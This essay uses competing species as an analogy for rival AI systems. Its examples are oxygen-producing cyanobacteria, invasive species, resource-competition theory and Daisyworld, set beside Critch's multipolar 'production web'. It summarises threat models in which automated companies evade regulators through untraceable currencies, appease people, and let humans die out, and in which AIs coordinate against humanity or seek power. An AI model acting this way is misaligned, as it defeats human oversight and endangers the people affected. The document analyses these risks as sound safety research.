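# Competing Species That Jointly Transformed the Biosphere, as an Analogy for Rival AI Systems

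## What the analogy claims, and what it is meant to answer

The comparison between competing species and rival AI systems is used to argue that competition does not necessarily protect those who take no part in it. It is meant to counter a recurring hope in writing about artificial intelligence that if many powerful AI systems have conflicting goals, each will keep the others from getting out of hand, and humanity will be safe. In ecology, rivals can fight over who gains while changing the world in the same direction. For example, two strains of microbe may compete for the same light while both give off oxygen. Creatures that are poisoned by oxygen are then in trouble whichever strain prospers.

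### The hope that rivals will check one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, draws on nature to argue that rival AIs could keep one another in check. Species have often bred out of control, he writes, and ecosystems recovered because competition curbed their growth. He concludes that anyone who fears a very clever AI should "give it rivals who are just as smart". His human precedents are the checks and balances of the American constitution and the competition that keeps companies from becoming monopolies. Having many AIs is not enough, in his view. They must also be independent of one another, roughly equal, and rewarded for holding each other to account, which he admits is difficult to set up. He also expects competing AIs to seek humans as allies, since human help might decide a close contest. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating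 Artificial Intelligence*, still wants a diversity of AI types "wide enough to check on each other", but adds that somebody has to make the rules because competition without regulation soon breaks down.

Other versions rely on fear. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* proposes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would not try to dominate because it would expect other superintelligences to destroy it, much as nuclear powers expect retaliation. This could hold even if none of them cared about people. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, writing in January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from strategy games, where the leading player can beat any one opponent but loses to a coalition. He also sees an advantage in having more than one powerful AI, since a mistake in the first need not be final if people can learn from it and build a better second. A well-behaved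 majority could also contain a rogue, he argues, provided that attack isn't much easier than defence.

All of these are mainly arguments that no single AI would end up ruling the rest, and it would take a further argument to show that people would be all right. In the games Beren describes, the players first expand into the land around them, then form coalitions once no free land is left. The resulting balance of power does little for anyone who was already living there. Brin's ecosystems raise the same difficulty, because an ecosystem can fill up with life again without regaining the species it lost.

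Critics of this hope usually doubt that the AIs would really be rivals. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes that humans vary enormously, while AI systems share training methods across the industry and may all derive from a handful of base models, so they could all fail in the same way at once. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, by the analyst Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, supposes that the AIs might coordinate against people, in which case only the balance of power between all the AIs and all the humans would matter. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses a related worry of the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that many co-equal AIs would cooperate well enough to act as one. Bayesian Investor describes the danger that the AIs might keep each other in check but still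 act toward humanity like an unchecked government that has little need of people.

The ecological argument does not depend on any of this. It concerns how competition changes the rivals' surroundings, and it can apply even if the rivals are different, independent and permanently hostile. They do not have to conspire, but there must be some reason why they would all push their surroundings the same way, and competition alone does not provide one.

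### The terms

An optimizer is a system that reliably steers its surroundings towards particular outcomes, as a chess program does. Organisms are optimizers only in a loose sense. Natural selection has favoured bacteria whose behaviour helps them leave descendants, but a bacterium has no picture of a future it is trying to bring about. Rivals are organisms, groups or AI systems that each do worse when the others do better. A bystander takes no part in the contest but lives in the environment that the rivals change.

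Suppose two haulage firms compete for the same contracts along the same road, and both firms' lorries fill the street with fumes. The fumes are a shared effect, meaning a change that all the rivals push in the same direction, whatever they are competing over. The people who live on the street are bystanders. The fumes are also a by-product, because neither firm is in business to produce them. A shared effect need not be a by-product. If both firms lobbied for a wider road and the council knocked down a row of houses to build it, the widening would be a shared effect that both had wanted.

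For AI systems, the usual reason to expect a shared effect is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as energy, materials and security. Amodei describes the standard reasoning before criticising it. If training rewards an AI for pursuing many different goals, from writing an app to designing a drug, then strategies that help with all of them will succeed repeatedly, and gaining power is one such strategy. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Their wishes seem compatible, since a cube can be red, but each has a reason to control anything that gives influence over the outcome, so they come into conflict over resources. A third person who needed some of those resources for food would lose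 out to either.

The limits of the thesis also apply to the analogy. Amodei thinks that people who hold the strong version mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes a machine with a single narrow goal, whereas the models his company studies seem to pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from their training. He still takes seriously the chance that some AI will be persistently destructive. TurnTrout's *Lower stakes alignment scenario* uses an extreme case, an AI in a half of the universe with no other humans to kill, to argue that power-seeking endangers people only in some environments. The analogy therefore requires that the bystander share a habitat with the rivals and need something there that they use up or spoil.

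### Three cases from the history of life

About 2.4 billion years ago, the Earth's atmosphere changed dramatically. QUT's *How we used AI to trace the evolution of bacteria on Earth* attributes the change to cyanobacteria, microbes that had begun to harvest energy from sunlight and gave off oxygen as waste. Oxygen was toxic to other microbes of the time, and Grist's *When a species poisons an entire planet* gives the popular account, in which a mass extinction of those microbes followed.

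The second case is invasive species. People have carried foreign plants and animals to islands, lakes and coasts around the world, often bringing several species to the same place, where they compete with each other for food or space. The native species that these newcomers eat, shade or crowd out may decline no matter which newcomer does best.

The third case is our own species. Human groups have competed for land, game and power for as long as we have records of them. Many large animals disappeared after people reached new continents and islands, and it made no difference to them which group won.

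Writers on AI usually cite these cases separately and for different purposes, so the argument that joins them is best treated as a common line of thought with no single author.

### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave an early version about machines in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In a "multipolar" future, several AI systems or AI-run organisations hold power and none dominates. Critch wanted stories in which humanity dies out in such a future and no single person or machine is to blame.

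His main story starts with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing technology companies turn it into software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, messages and office politics and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that decline to use it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces the chief executive at some firms.

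The automated firms negotiate faster than firms run by people, and they begin to trade mostly with one another. Companies in materials, construction and utilities link up with robotic manufacturers until the group, called the production web, can run without anything from outside. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, programs and robots replace the remaining staff, who leave with generous pensions.

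At this stage life is pleasant for most people, because goods are cheap and plentiful. In Critch's account, this abundance protects the companies, because it is hard to persuade a court that a company does harm when it sells people what they want for very little. Regulators lose track of the companies' activities because the companies abandon bank money for digital currencies that leave no paper trail. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories, which are well defended, and the companies have no further reason to keep people happy. Eventually, "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines" run out. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

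Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and governments do demand proper reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the stricter ones have to follow or fall behind. He calls what the versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", and his everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps everyone on course. It rewards whichever firm automates next, so aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough to stop the process.

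Two of his faster stories concern the idea that rivals hold each other in check. In one, three automated organisations start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a fight, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each expands and fortifies its own as quickly as it can in case the others attack. The balance of power prevents conquest, but humans die out under it. In the other story, two countries deter each other with automatic retaliation, much like the nuclear-style deterrence in *A Dark Forest of ASIs*. Then one system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone.

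These are stories, so they show that the outcome is conceivable and suggest where to look for its causes, but they are not evidence that it would happen. The main one also mixes two causes, competition and bad goals. The firms' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to yield productive business practices, so the software's alignment (the degree to which its goals agree with those of the people it affects) is poor from the start. Software that did what shareholders wanted would presumably try to keep them alive. Critch doesn't try to estimate how much of the disaster comes from competition and how much from bad goals that competition merely spread. He recommends working on both, by giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He credits several forerunners, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who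 in 2016 wrote about an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans and gradually come to disregard human values.

### How to test an analogy

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, gave the usual framework for analysing analogies in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her example compared gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such similarities the positive analogy. The negative analogy consists of differences, such as the fact that billiard balls have colours and molecules don't. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of billiard balls that molecules are not yet known to have or lack.

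The neutral part is the reason for drawing the comparison. In a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse explains that an analogy can suggest extensions of a theory because we know more about the familiar thing than about the thing we are trying to understand. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* also describes analogies as aids to discovery. How far to trust the suggestion depends on how similar the two things are. The philosopher Francesco Nappo notes that a vaccine trial in mice gives us more confidence about humans than a trial in lizards would. By that standard, cyanobacteria are very unlike an AI company, and human groups, which plan and bargain, are much more like one. Overall resemblance can mislead, though, because only some features are relevant, such as a mouse's immune system when testing vaccines.

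So the comparison has to cover the five features the inference depends on: the rivals, what they compete for, their shared effect, the bystander's needs, and what could stop the process. The production web represents AI in the table because it is specific enough to fill in every row.

| | Oxygen-producing microbes | Invasive species | Human groups | Production web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
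| Rivals | Strains of cyanobacteria | Newcomers to one habitat | Bands, tribes, states | Automated companies |
| What they contest | Light and nutrients | Food and space | Land, game, power | Business and materials |
| Shared effect | Oxygen in sea and air | Fewer natives, altered habitat | Fewer large animals, cleared land | Loss of farmland, water and oxygen |
| Bystander's needs | Surroundings free of oxygen | Its former food and shelter | Habitat, and time to breed | Food, water, air |
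| What could stop it | Lack of nutrients, minerals that absorb oxygen | Predators, disease, removal by people | Scarcity, custom, law | Law, or agreement to compete less |

The question in each case is whether rivalry cancelled the harm to bystanders, reduced it, left it unchanged or increased it. The answer depends largely on the second row. Cyanobacteria never competed over how much oxygen was in the air. If some had needed oxygen-free air and worked to keep it that way, their efforts would have opposed those of the others, and ecological theory has an algebra for how such efforts combine. AI systems might be opposed in this way over human welfare, if some wanted humans to flourish and others didn't. There would then be more reason to hope that rivals would check one another than there is among microbes.

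Being useful can also protect a bystander. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. It also notes that humans could wipe out bees but depend on them for pollination. In Critch's story, people have this protection only while the companies still need to appease them.

Grist describes a natural delay in the rise of oxygen. Iron and other minerals absorbed the first of it, and it began to accumulate only once they could absorb no more. The rivals in the production web have owners, governments and courts around them, and unlike microbes, they could in principle agree to slow down. But they could also make agreements for other purposes, as the factories in Critch's faster story do when they agree to divide up the Earth.

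## When rival efforts cancel and when they add up: ecological theory

A small calculation shows how a contest can end in a draw while its side effects add up. Ecologists' models of competition, habitat change and predation help explain when this is likely.

### The contested part and the shared part

In a hypothetical example, one army pushes a front line four miles east, another pushes it four miles west, and a third guards its own camp. Each cuts down one square mile of the same forest for fuel. If we write each army's effect as miles the line moves east, then square miles of forest cut, the three effects are (+4, +1), (-4, +1) and (0, +1), which sum to (0, +3). The line is back where it started, but the forest has lost three times as much as one army would have taken. The stalemate doesn't help the animals that live there. Offsetting their loss would take an army that protected trees,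 whose second number would be negative.

Fighting does use up effort, though, and soldiers at the front can't cut wood. Let s be the fraction of each army's effort that fighting wastes. An army with nobody to fight fells 1 unit. N equal armies fell N(1 - s) units between them, which is less than 1 only if

s > 1 - 1/N

The break-even fraction is one half for two armies, two-thirds for three and nine-tenths for ten. If two armies each waste 30 per cent of their effort, they fell 1.4 units together. Their joint effect is sub-additive, since they would have felled 2 without fighting, but it is still more than the 1 unit a single army would fell. Their effects cancel, in the sense that the two together do less damage than either would alone, only when they waste more than half their effort.

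The formula assumes that every new army brings its own woodcutters. If the armies had to share a fixed stock of axes, N of them could fell no more trees than one army could, and any time lost to fighting would leave some trees standing. Many cases will lie in between. If N armies have C times the cutting capacity of one, the break-even fraction is 1 - 1/C, so ten armies with twice the capacity of one would do less damage than one if they wasted more than half their effort.

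The formula also leaves out any damage that fighting does to the forest. If an hour of fighting destroys half as many trees as an hour of felling, perhaps because shells start fires, two armies will always destroy at least as many trees as one army would alone, however much they fight.

### What the better competitor leaves behind

The effects of living things are harder to add up because their numbers change. A population grows until something stops it, often a shortage that it has caused itself. The ecologist David Tilman based his theory of resource competition on this. In *Resources*, Tilman (1980) objected that the traditional equations described how much one species held back another but not why. In his own equations, species affect one another only by consuming what they all need.

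For one consumer living on one resource, a common version of the growth equation is

dN/dt = N × [rR/(K + R) - m]

Here N is the number of consumers, R is the level of the resource, r is the maximum growth rate and m is the death rate. K is the half-saturation level, the amount of resource at which growth reaches half its maximum. The fraction in the brackets is the rate of reproduction, so the population grows while that fraction is larger than m and shrinks while it is smaller. Setting the two equal and solving for R gives the level at which the consumer just persists, which ecologists call R* (pronounced "R star"):

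R* = mK/(r - m)

If a few consumers with r = 1, m = 0.5 and K = 4 enter a lake where the resource stands at 10, they multiply and eat it down to their R*, which is 4. At that level births only replace deaths, so the population and the resource both hold steady.

Now a rival arrives that is identical except that K = 2, so its R* is 2. With the resource at 4, the newcomer reproduces at a rate of 0.67 and dies at 0.5, so it increases and pushes the resource down further. By the time the resource has fallen to 3, the original consumer reproduces at only 0.43, below its death rate. It eventually dies out, and the newcomer keeps lowering the resource until it reaches 2.

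Suppose that a third species needs a resource level of 3, but something other than the resource, such as a shortage of places to breed, keeps it scarce. It survives alongside the first consumer, which leaves 4, and dies out after the better rival arrives. Without the other limit, the third species should displace the first consumer by the same rule, because it can live on less. It is a bystander in the sense that it is too rare to affect the contest, but its survival depends on which competitor wins.

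Rivalry does not cancel the harm in this example. Alone, the first consumer removes 6 of the original 10 units and the second removes 8. Together they end up removing 8, which is less than the sum of 14 but as much as the second would remove alone. The bystander therefore ends up worse off than with the first consumer alone, and no better or worse off than with the second alone.

*A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) shows that the same result holds for any number of species in a chemostat, a stirred tank into which nutrients flow at a steady rate while the contents wash out at the same rate. Each species has a "break-even concentration", which is another name for R*. If no two species have the same value, the one with the lowest outlasts all the others, provided the inflow is rich enough to support it.

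Each extra entrant therefore raises the chance that at least one has a very low R*. If half of all potential colonists had an R* below 3, a single arrival would have a 50 per cent chance of eliminating the bystander. The chance would be 75 per cent with two arrivals and 97 per cent with five. *Plant diversity and ecosystem productivity* (Tilman, Lehman and Thomson, 1997) analysed communities of randomly chosen competitors and found that average productivity rises with the number of species and then levels off. Its two models of nutrient competition also predict that diverse communities retain more of their nutrients. Added competitors therefore usually help bystanders that eat plants, but harm a small plant that needs the nutrients left in the soil.

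### Where the simple rule breaks down

The R* rule assumes that one resource limits all the competitors, that the habitat is well mixed, that conditions are steady and that the competitors do not interfere with each other directly. It has still done well in tests. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75 per cent of tests supported Tilman's theory. Of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae), 23 strongly supported it. Much less is known about natural communities in changeable conditions. The tests concern which competitor wins, so they support the bystander argument only indirectly.

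Chance can overturn the prediction when the rivals are nearly equal or start with few individuals. Pedruski, Fussmann and Gonzalez (2015), in *Predicting the outcome of competition when fitness inequality is variable*, simulated pairs of competitors with random births and deaths, starting with between 1 and 512 individuals of each. The worse competitor took over in 0 to 34 per cent of runs, depending on the conditions. In other runs, both survived or both died out. It matters little to a bystander which of two near-equals wins, since they leave almost the same amount of resource, but the bystander would benefit substantially if both died out.

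*Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) reports that fluctuating conditions can also allow rivals to coexist. A second resource can do the same. Tilman's main condition for stable coexistence on two resources is that each species takes proportionately more of the resource that most limits its own growth than the other species does. Each species then limits its own growth more than its rival's.

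Two rival species can harm other species more by coexisting than they would if one excluded the other. Suppose a soil would contain 10 units each of nitrogen and phosphorus if nothing grew there. Plant A takes them up in the ratio 2:1 and can't persist if nitrogen falls below 2. Plant B takes them up in the ratio 1:2 and can't persist if phosphorus falls below 2. Each needs only 1 unit of the other nutrient. Under Tilman's assumptions about supply, A alone leaves 2 units of nitrogen and 6 of phosphorus, B alone leaves 6 of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus, and together they leave 2 of each. The plants are rivals, since each is a third less abundant than it would be alone. But a scarce herb that needs 4 units of phosphorus and hardly any nitrogen could live with A alone and would die out if B grew there too.

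Bystander species have a better chance where mixing is poor. A consumer that depletes only its immediate neighbourhood leaves other patches untouched, and a rare species may survive there. Tilman found that, in theory, an unlimited number of species competing for essential resources could coexist in a sufficiently varied environment.

Direct interference is the exception most relevant to the idea of rivals checking each other. Tilman's equations leave out fighting and poisoning, but both can be included by raising the death rate. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* points out that R* rises when cells die or wash out faster, and that this can let a species that grows quickly when resources are plentiful outcompete the others. In the lake example, if fighting raised the better consumer's death rate from 0.5 to just above 0.6, its R* would rise from 2 to just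 above 3, and the bystander would survive. The rivals would protect a third party by hurting each other, but only while both were still there to fight. If the better consumer still drives the other to extinction, the deaths from fighting stop, the resource falls to 2 and the bystander dies out.

### Altering the habitat

Consumption of a resource limits itself, because the consumers starve when too little is left. Organisms can also change a habitat physically or chemically without eating anything in it, and this affects which other species can live there. Ecologists call this ecosystem engineering. The usual example is a beaver dam, which turns a stream into a pond, helping some species and harming others. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, adds that later generations can inherit such structures. The related theory of niche construction describes how, over evolutionary time,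 organisms change their surroundings and the changed surroundings affect which of their descendants do well.

Two rival beaver colonies may fight over a valley while both flood it, and the loser's dam remains after the loser has gone. The effects of engineering can therefore add up over time even when only one competitor is alive at any moment. The R* rule includes no such lasting effect, because a defeated consumer stops eating. Waste can build up in the same way as the effects of engineering, and the food shortage that stops a consumer need not stop this buildup.

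Competition can still reduce a by-product if the rivals differ in how much of it they make. Suppose a pond has enough nutrients for 100 units of growth a year, and its only microbe releases one unit of poison for every unit it grows. If a rival that releases none takes half the nutrients, the yearly release falls from 100 to 50. If the rival releases poison at the same rate, the total stays at 100, because the two microbes are dividing a fixed supply of nutrients. This kind of displacement could have mattered when early photosynthetic bacteria that gave off no oxygen competed with those that did. It depends on the cleaner microbe winning a good share of the nutrients, and releasing less of the by-product doesn't in itself help it compete.

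### Daisyworld

Daisyworld is the best-known model in which rivals' side effects do oppose each other. Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), in *Daisyworld*, explain that it was a reply to early critics of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. These critics, including Richard Dawkins, said that this would require organisms to have foresight or to plan. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, imagined a planet with only black and white daisies, orbiting a sun that slowly brightens.

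Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5°C and not at all below 5°C or above 40°C. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground, so they are warmer than their surroundings, and white daisies are cooler. While the sun is dim, this warmth gives black daisies an advantage. As they spread, the planet reflects less sunlight and warms. The warming then begins to favour white daisies, which spread and cool the planet by reflecting more light. Each kind therefore changes the climate in a way that helps its rival, and neither can take over while the sun's brightness stays in the middle range.

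In the equations, a daisy's growth rate at a local temperature T is 1 - 0.003265(22.5 - T)². Both kinds compete for the same bare ground and die at the same rate, so once their numbers have settled, they must be growing equally fast. Because black patches are always warmer than white ones, the two can grow equally fast only if they are equally far from the ideal temperature of 22.5°C, on opposite sides of it. With the paper's values, the black patches settle at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C, and these temperatures stay the same as the sun brightens, as long as both kinds survive.

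Oddly, the planet's average temperature falls slightly as its sun gets stronger. More sunlight means more white daisies, which make the planet paler. Black patches are then darker relative to the planet as a whole, which would warm them above 27.5°C if the average temperature didn't fall.

In the army analogy's terms, the black and white daisies compete over ground and have opposite effects on temperature. A third species that liked mild weather would benefit from both. But rivalry doesn't fully explain the steady temperature. When Watson and Lovelock let only black daisies grow, the temperature was still much steadier than on a lifeless planet. Black daisies warm the planet only until the heat slows their growth, and they thin out if it gets hotter.

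Watson and Lovelock then made both kinds of daisy cool the planet by adding white clouds that formed only above the black ones. The white daisies died out, because black ones were warmer and grew better in the cold. The black daisies still steadied the temperature, since too much cooling slowed their growth. So even a shared effect can limit itself if it harms those who produce it. But that limit depends on what the daisies can tolerate, and other species may need different conditions. Without the clouds, for example, black daisies would warm the cold, bare planet and kill off a lichen that could live there but not above 10°C, long before the heat harmed the daisies.

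With white daisies alone, the model also shows hysteresis, meaning that reversing the cause of a change by the same amount does not undo the change. A balance that fails can therefore be much harder to restore than to maintain. White daisies can keep themselves cool under a sun that would make bare ground too hot for them. If the sun gets too strong even for that, they die and the planet heats up further. Dimming the sun to its previous level isn't enough to let them regrow, because the bare ground is still too hot.

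Critics have often complained that Daisyworld is too unlike Earth. Wikipedia also lists objections that the model needs an arbitrary death rate to work and confuses what happens to species with what happens to individuals. Watson and Lovelock themselves called any extrapolation to Earth tenuous, but they thought one feature carries over, which is that all living things grow best within some range of temperatures.

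The model is hard to generalise mainly because its stability comes from its assumptions. All the daisies grow best at the same fixed temperature, and the colour that helps a daisy in the cold also warms the planet. Nothing guarantees that a real organism's waste will help its competitors. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) relaxed some of the assumptions and found that mutation followed by natural selection can produce regulation and widen its range. They also found that organisms which adapt to prevailing conditions can survive a wider range of forcing, meaning outside pressure such as a brighter sun. This adaptation could harm other species, because daisies that evolved to grow well in heat could keep warming the planet beyond what the others can tolerate.

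### Predators, grazers and plants

One organism can also accidentally protect another by eating the animals that feed on it. Sea otters eat sea urchins, which eat kelp, the large seaweed that forms underwater forests. The otters therefore protect the kelp and the many fish that shelter in it. Where hunters wiped out the otters for their fur, urchins could multiply and strip the seabed of kelp. Ecologists call such a chain of effects a trophic cascade.

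The kelp, a third party, survives because otters reliably eat urchins. But otters and urchins aren't rivals in the strict sense, because the harm goes only one way and otters do better when urchins are plentiful.

If two predators compete for the same urchins, the R* rule leads to the opposite conclusion from before. Tilman meant his approach to cover predators as well as plants, though he noted that living prey are more complicated than a mineral nutrient. If kelp can survive only where there are fewer than three urchins per square metre, a predator that leaves four can't save it. But if a more efficient predator displaces the first and leaves two, the kelp recovers. Competition has again reduced the contested resource, but this time the reduction helps the bystander. Fighting between the predators would have the reverse effect, since more pred ​ator deaths would leave more urchins alive.

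Whether a predator protects the kelp also depends on how many links the food chain has. A killer whale that ate otters would harm the kelp by leaving more urchins to graze on it, again without any interest in the kelp.

### What separates the two outcomes

To predict whether a contest will protect a bystander, we should ask what the bystander needs and whether each contestant increases or reduces it. We can learn very little from how hostile the contestants are to each other. The two consumers in the lake were completely opposed, but both lowered the level of the resource. Otters protect kelp even though they are indifferent to it.

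When rivals push in opposite directions, their effects keep cancelling only while both rivals survive. Black and white daisies help each other survive because each makes conditions better for the other. In the lake, the worse consumer has no such support, and once it dies out, any restraint it exerted by fighting ends too. A balance between rivals needs something that helps whichever side is losing, and competition for a single resource doesn't provide that.

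When all the rivals change the environment in the same direction, the bystander depends on something limiting the change. Fighting between the rivals may waste enough effort to outweigh the capacity that the extra rivals add. For two equal rivals that each bring their own capacity, fighting would have to waste more than half of their combined effort. If fighting wastes too little, the change continues until it harms the rivals themselves or they run out of what they need to cause it, and the bystander is safe only if it can tolerate more change than that. How far real rivals add to, overlap with or offset each other's damage has to be measured, as ecologists have tried to do with pairs of invasive species. If the change shows hysteresis, a limit that takes effect too late may prevent further damage without restoring the bystander's habitat.

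## Geological and genetic evidence: the microbes that oxygenated the Earth

Around 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event, the oxygen that cyanobacteria released went from a trace gas to a permanent part of the Earth's atmosphere. The oxygen poisoned some microbes, which is the reverse of the danger in Critch's production web, where people die because machines use oxygen up.

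The case fits the analogy less well than short summaries suggest, because some of the cyanobacteria's main rivals made no oxygen and there is very little direct evidence for the mass extinction that popular accounts describe.

### Where the oxygen came from and where it went

Photosynthesis uses light to turn carbon dioxide into the material of living cells. This takes electrons, which the cell must get from another substance. Cyanobacteria take them from water, and splitting the water releases oxygen. Older photosynthetic bacteria use dissolved iron, hydrogen or hydrogen sulfide, as *Nutrient Acquisition and the Metabolic Potential of Photoferrotrophic Chlorobi* explains, and they release no oxygen. The ones that use iron leave rust behind. In the reaction given by *Inhibition of phototrophic iron oxidation by nitric oxide in ferruginous environments*, the cell turns four atoms of iron to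 rust for every atom of carbon it takes in.

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) suggests that splitting water was an unlikely innovation. It requires two light-gathering systems working together and a unique catalyst, and it seems to have evolved only once. Plants and algae got the ability from cyanobacteria that came to live inside other cells.

Oxygen did not build up as soon as cyanobacteria began to make it. A dead cell's decay uses up about as much oxygen as the cell released while growing, so a surplus remains only if mud buries some of the dead cells before they decay. On the early Earth, even that surplus soon reacted with the abundant dissolved iron in the sea or with volcanic gases and methane in the air. Watson thinks more life may at first have meant more methane rather than more oxygen.

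In his account, two slow changes eventually let oxygen accumulate. Hydrogen from the methane escaped into space, and the Earth's interior gave off less of the material that reacts with oxygen. Once oxygen passed a few parts per million, it rose quickly and stayed.

### How geologists date the rise

Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, list several kinds of rock that changed at about the same time. Iron dissolves in water that has no oxygen and turns to solid rust in water that has some. Before the event, thick beds of iron formed on the seafloor, which required currents to carry dissolved iron over long distances. Afterwards such beds became uncommon, apart from a couple of later periods when they formed again. River sands from before the event also contain grains of pyrite and uraninite, which break down in oxygen.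 These grains disappear from later sands, while rusty red sediments appear on land and sulfate salts in the sea.

The most sensitive evidence comes from sulfur isotopes, which are sulfur atoms of different mass. Most natural processes separate isotopes by mass, with a two-unit difference having about twice the effect of a one-unit difference. Sulfur in the oldest rocks breaks this pattern, and the best explanation is that sunlight acted on sulfur gases in air with almost no oxygen. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the permanent disappearance of this anomaly to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago, and interprets it as evidence that oxygen had passed a millionth of its present level. Watson dates the Great Oxidation Event to about 2.45 billion years ago, so "2.4 billion" is approximate.

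Olejarz and colleagues estimate that oxygen rose at least a thousandfold, from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level to between 1 and 10 per cent of it. Watson's figure of roughly 1 per cent of the whole atmosphere falls within that range. Oxygen makes up about 21 per cent of the air today, so his figure is about 5 per cent of the present level.

### A contest for phosphate

All cells need phosphate, which was probably scarce in the early ocean. Cyanobacteria had to compete for it with the bacteria that used iron. Olejarz and colleagues describe this contest with five equations, one for each population and one for each of three chemicals:

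- The iron users multiply at a rate equal to the iron level times the phosphate level, and die at a rate of 1.
- Cyanobacteria multiply at a rate equal to c times the phosphate level, and also die at a rate of 1.
- Dissolved iron arrives at a rate f1. It leaves when the iron users take it up, when it reacts with oxygen, and through other chemical processes in proportion to its level.
- Phosphate arrives at a rate f2. It leaves when either population takes it up, and through other chemical processes in proportion to its level.
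- Cyanobacteria release a units of oxygen for each unit of phosphate they take up. Oxygen leaves by reacting with dissolved iron, and other sinks remove it at b times its level.

Small numbers of both kinds of bacteria also keep arriving from places where they are safe, so neither is ever absent. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers below illustrate how the parts interact; they aren't estimates for a real sea.

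As in resource competition theory, the population that can live on less phosphate wins. Cyanobacteria break even at a phosphate level of 1/c, which is 0.1 if c = 10. The iron users break even when iron times phosphate equals 1, so in this case they win only if iron stays above 10.

Suppose that the iron users have the sea to themselves. They take up iron and phosphate in equal amounts, and what they leave drains away at the same rate for both, so the gap between the iron and phosphate left in the water equals the gap between the two supplies. At the tipping point, with iron at 10 and phosphate at 0.1, the gap is 9.9. A larger gap keeps cyanobacteria out. In general, the old community resists invasion if

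f1 - f2 > (c + 1)(c - 1)/c

If f2 = 80, this means an iron supply above 89.9.

When cyanobacteria have the sea to themselves, they have an additional defence, because their oxygen rusts the iron that their rivals need. They resist invasion if

a(c × f2 - 1) > (b + c)(f1 - c)

With a = 10 and b = 80, this holds when the iron supply is below about 98.8. Between 89.9 and 98.8, each community can keep the other out, so whichever is already there stays.

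In the model, the iron supply falls slowly from 100. At 95, cyanobacteria could stay dominant if they already were, but they are too scarce to make enough oxygen to clear the iron. Just below 89.9, they start to spread. Their oxygen removes iron, the iron users decline, and that frees phosphate for still more cyanobacteria. Oxygen jumps from almost nothing to about 9 units. The model shows hysteresis, so raising the iron supply back to 95 doesn't restore the old community. The supply would have to pass 98.8.

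If b = 100, other sinks remove oxygen faster and the second threshold drops to about 82.6. There is now a range in which neither population can exclude the other.

| Iron supply (f1) | Result if b = 80 | Result if b = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 98.8 | Iron users only | Iron users only |
| 89.9 to 98.8 | Whichever was there first | Iron users only |
| 82.6 to 89.9 | Cyanobacteria only | Both |
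| Below 82.6 | Cyanobacteria only | Cyanobacteria only |

With b = 100, oxygen rises gradually as the iron supply falls, and falls again if the supply recovers. The change is sudden whenever b is less than c(a - 1), which is 90 in this example. Oxygen has to last long enough to remove a lot of iron, or the feedback is too weak for cyanobacteria to take over completely.

The model also suggests that changes in the sinks may not have been enough by themselves. While cyanobacteria were rare, halving the rate at which volcanic gases absorbed oxygen would have made little difference, because there was so little oxygen to absorb. Olejarz and colleagues think a falling supply of iron and a rising supply of phosphate are more likely triggers. A cooling mantle and the emergence of continents from the sea could have caused both.

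A sudden rise in oxygen doesn't prove that a contest like this took place. Olejarz and colleagues describe an earlier model by Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson that produces hysteresis from the atmosphere alone. In that model, enough oxygen creates an ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light and so slows the reactions with methane that use up oxygen.

### Rivals that held oxygen back

In the same equations, iron users lower the oxygen level. With b = 100 and an iron supply of 86, cyanobacteria alone would keep oxygen at about 7.2 units, but with iron users also present the level is 3.9. In the range where either community can dominate the sea, established iron users prevent nearly all the oxygen that cyanobacteria would produce alone.

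The iron-using microbes took phosphate that the oxygen-producing cyanobacteria needed. This accidentally protected microbes that oxygen poisoned, much as otters protect kelp by eating urchins.

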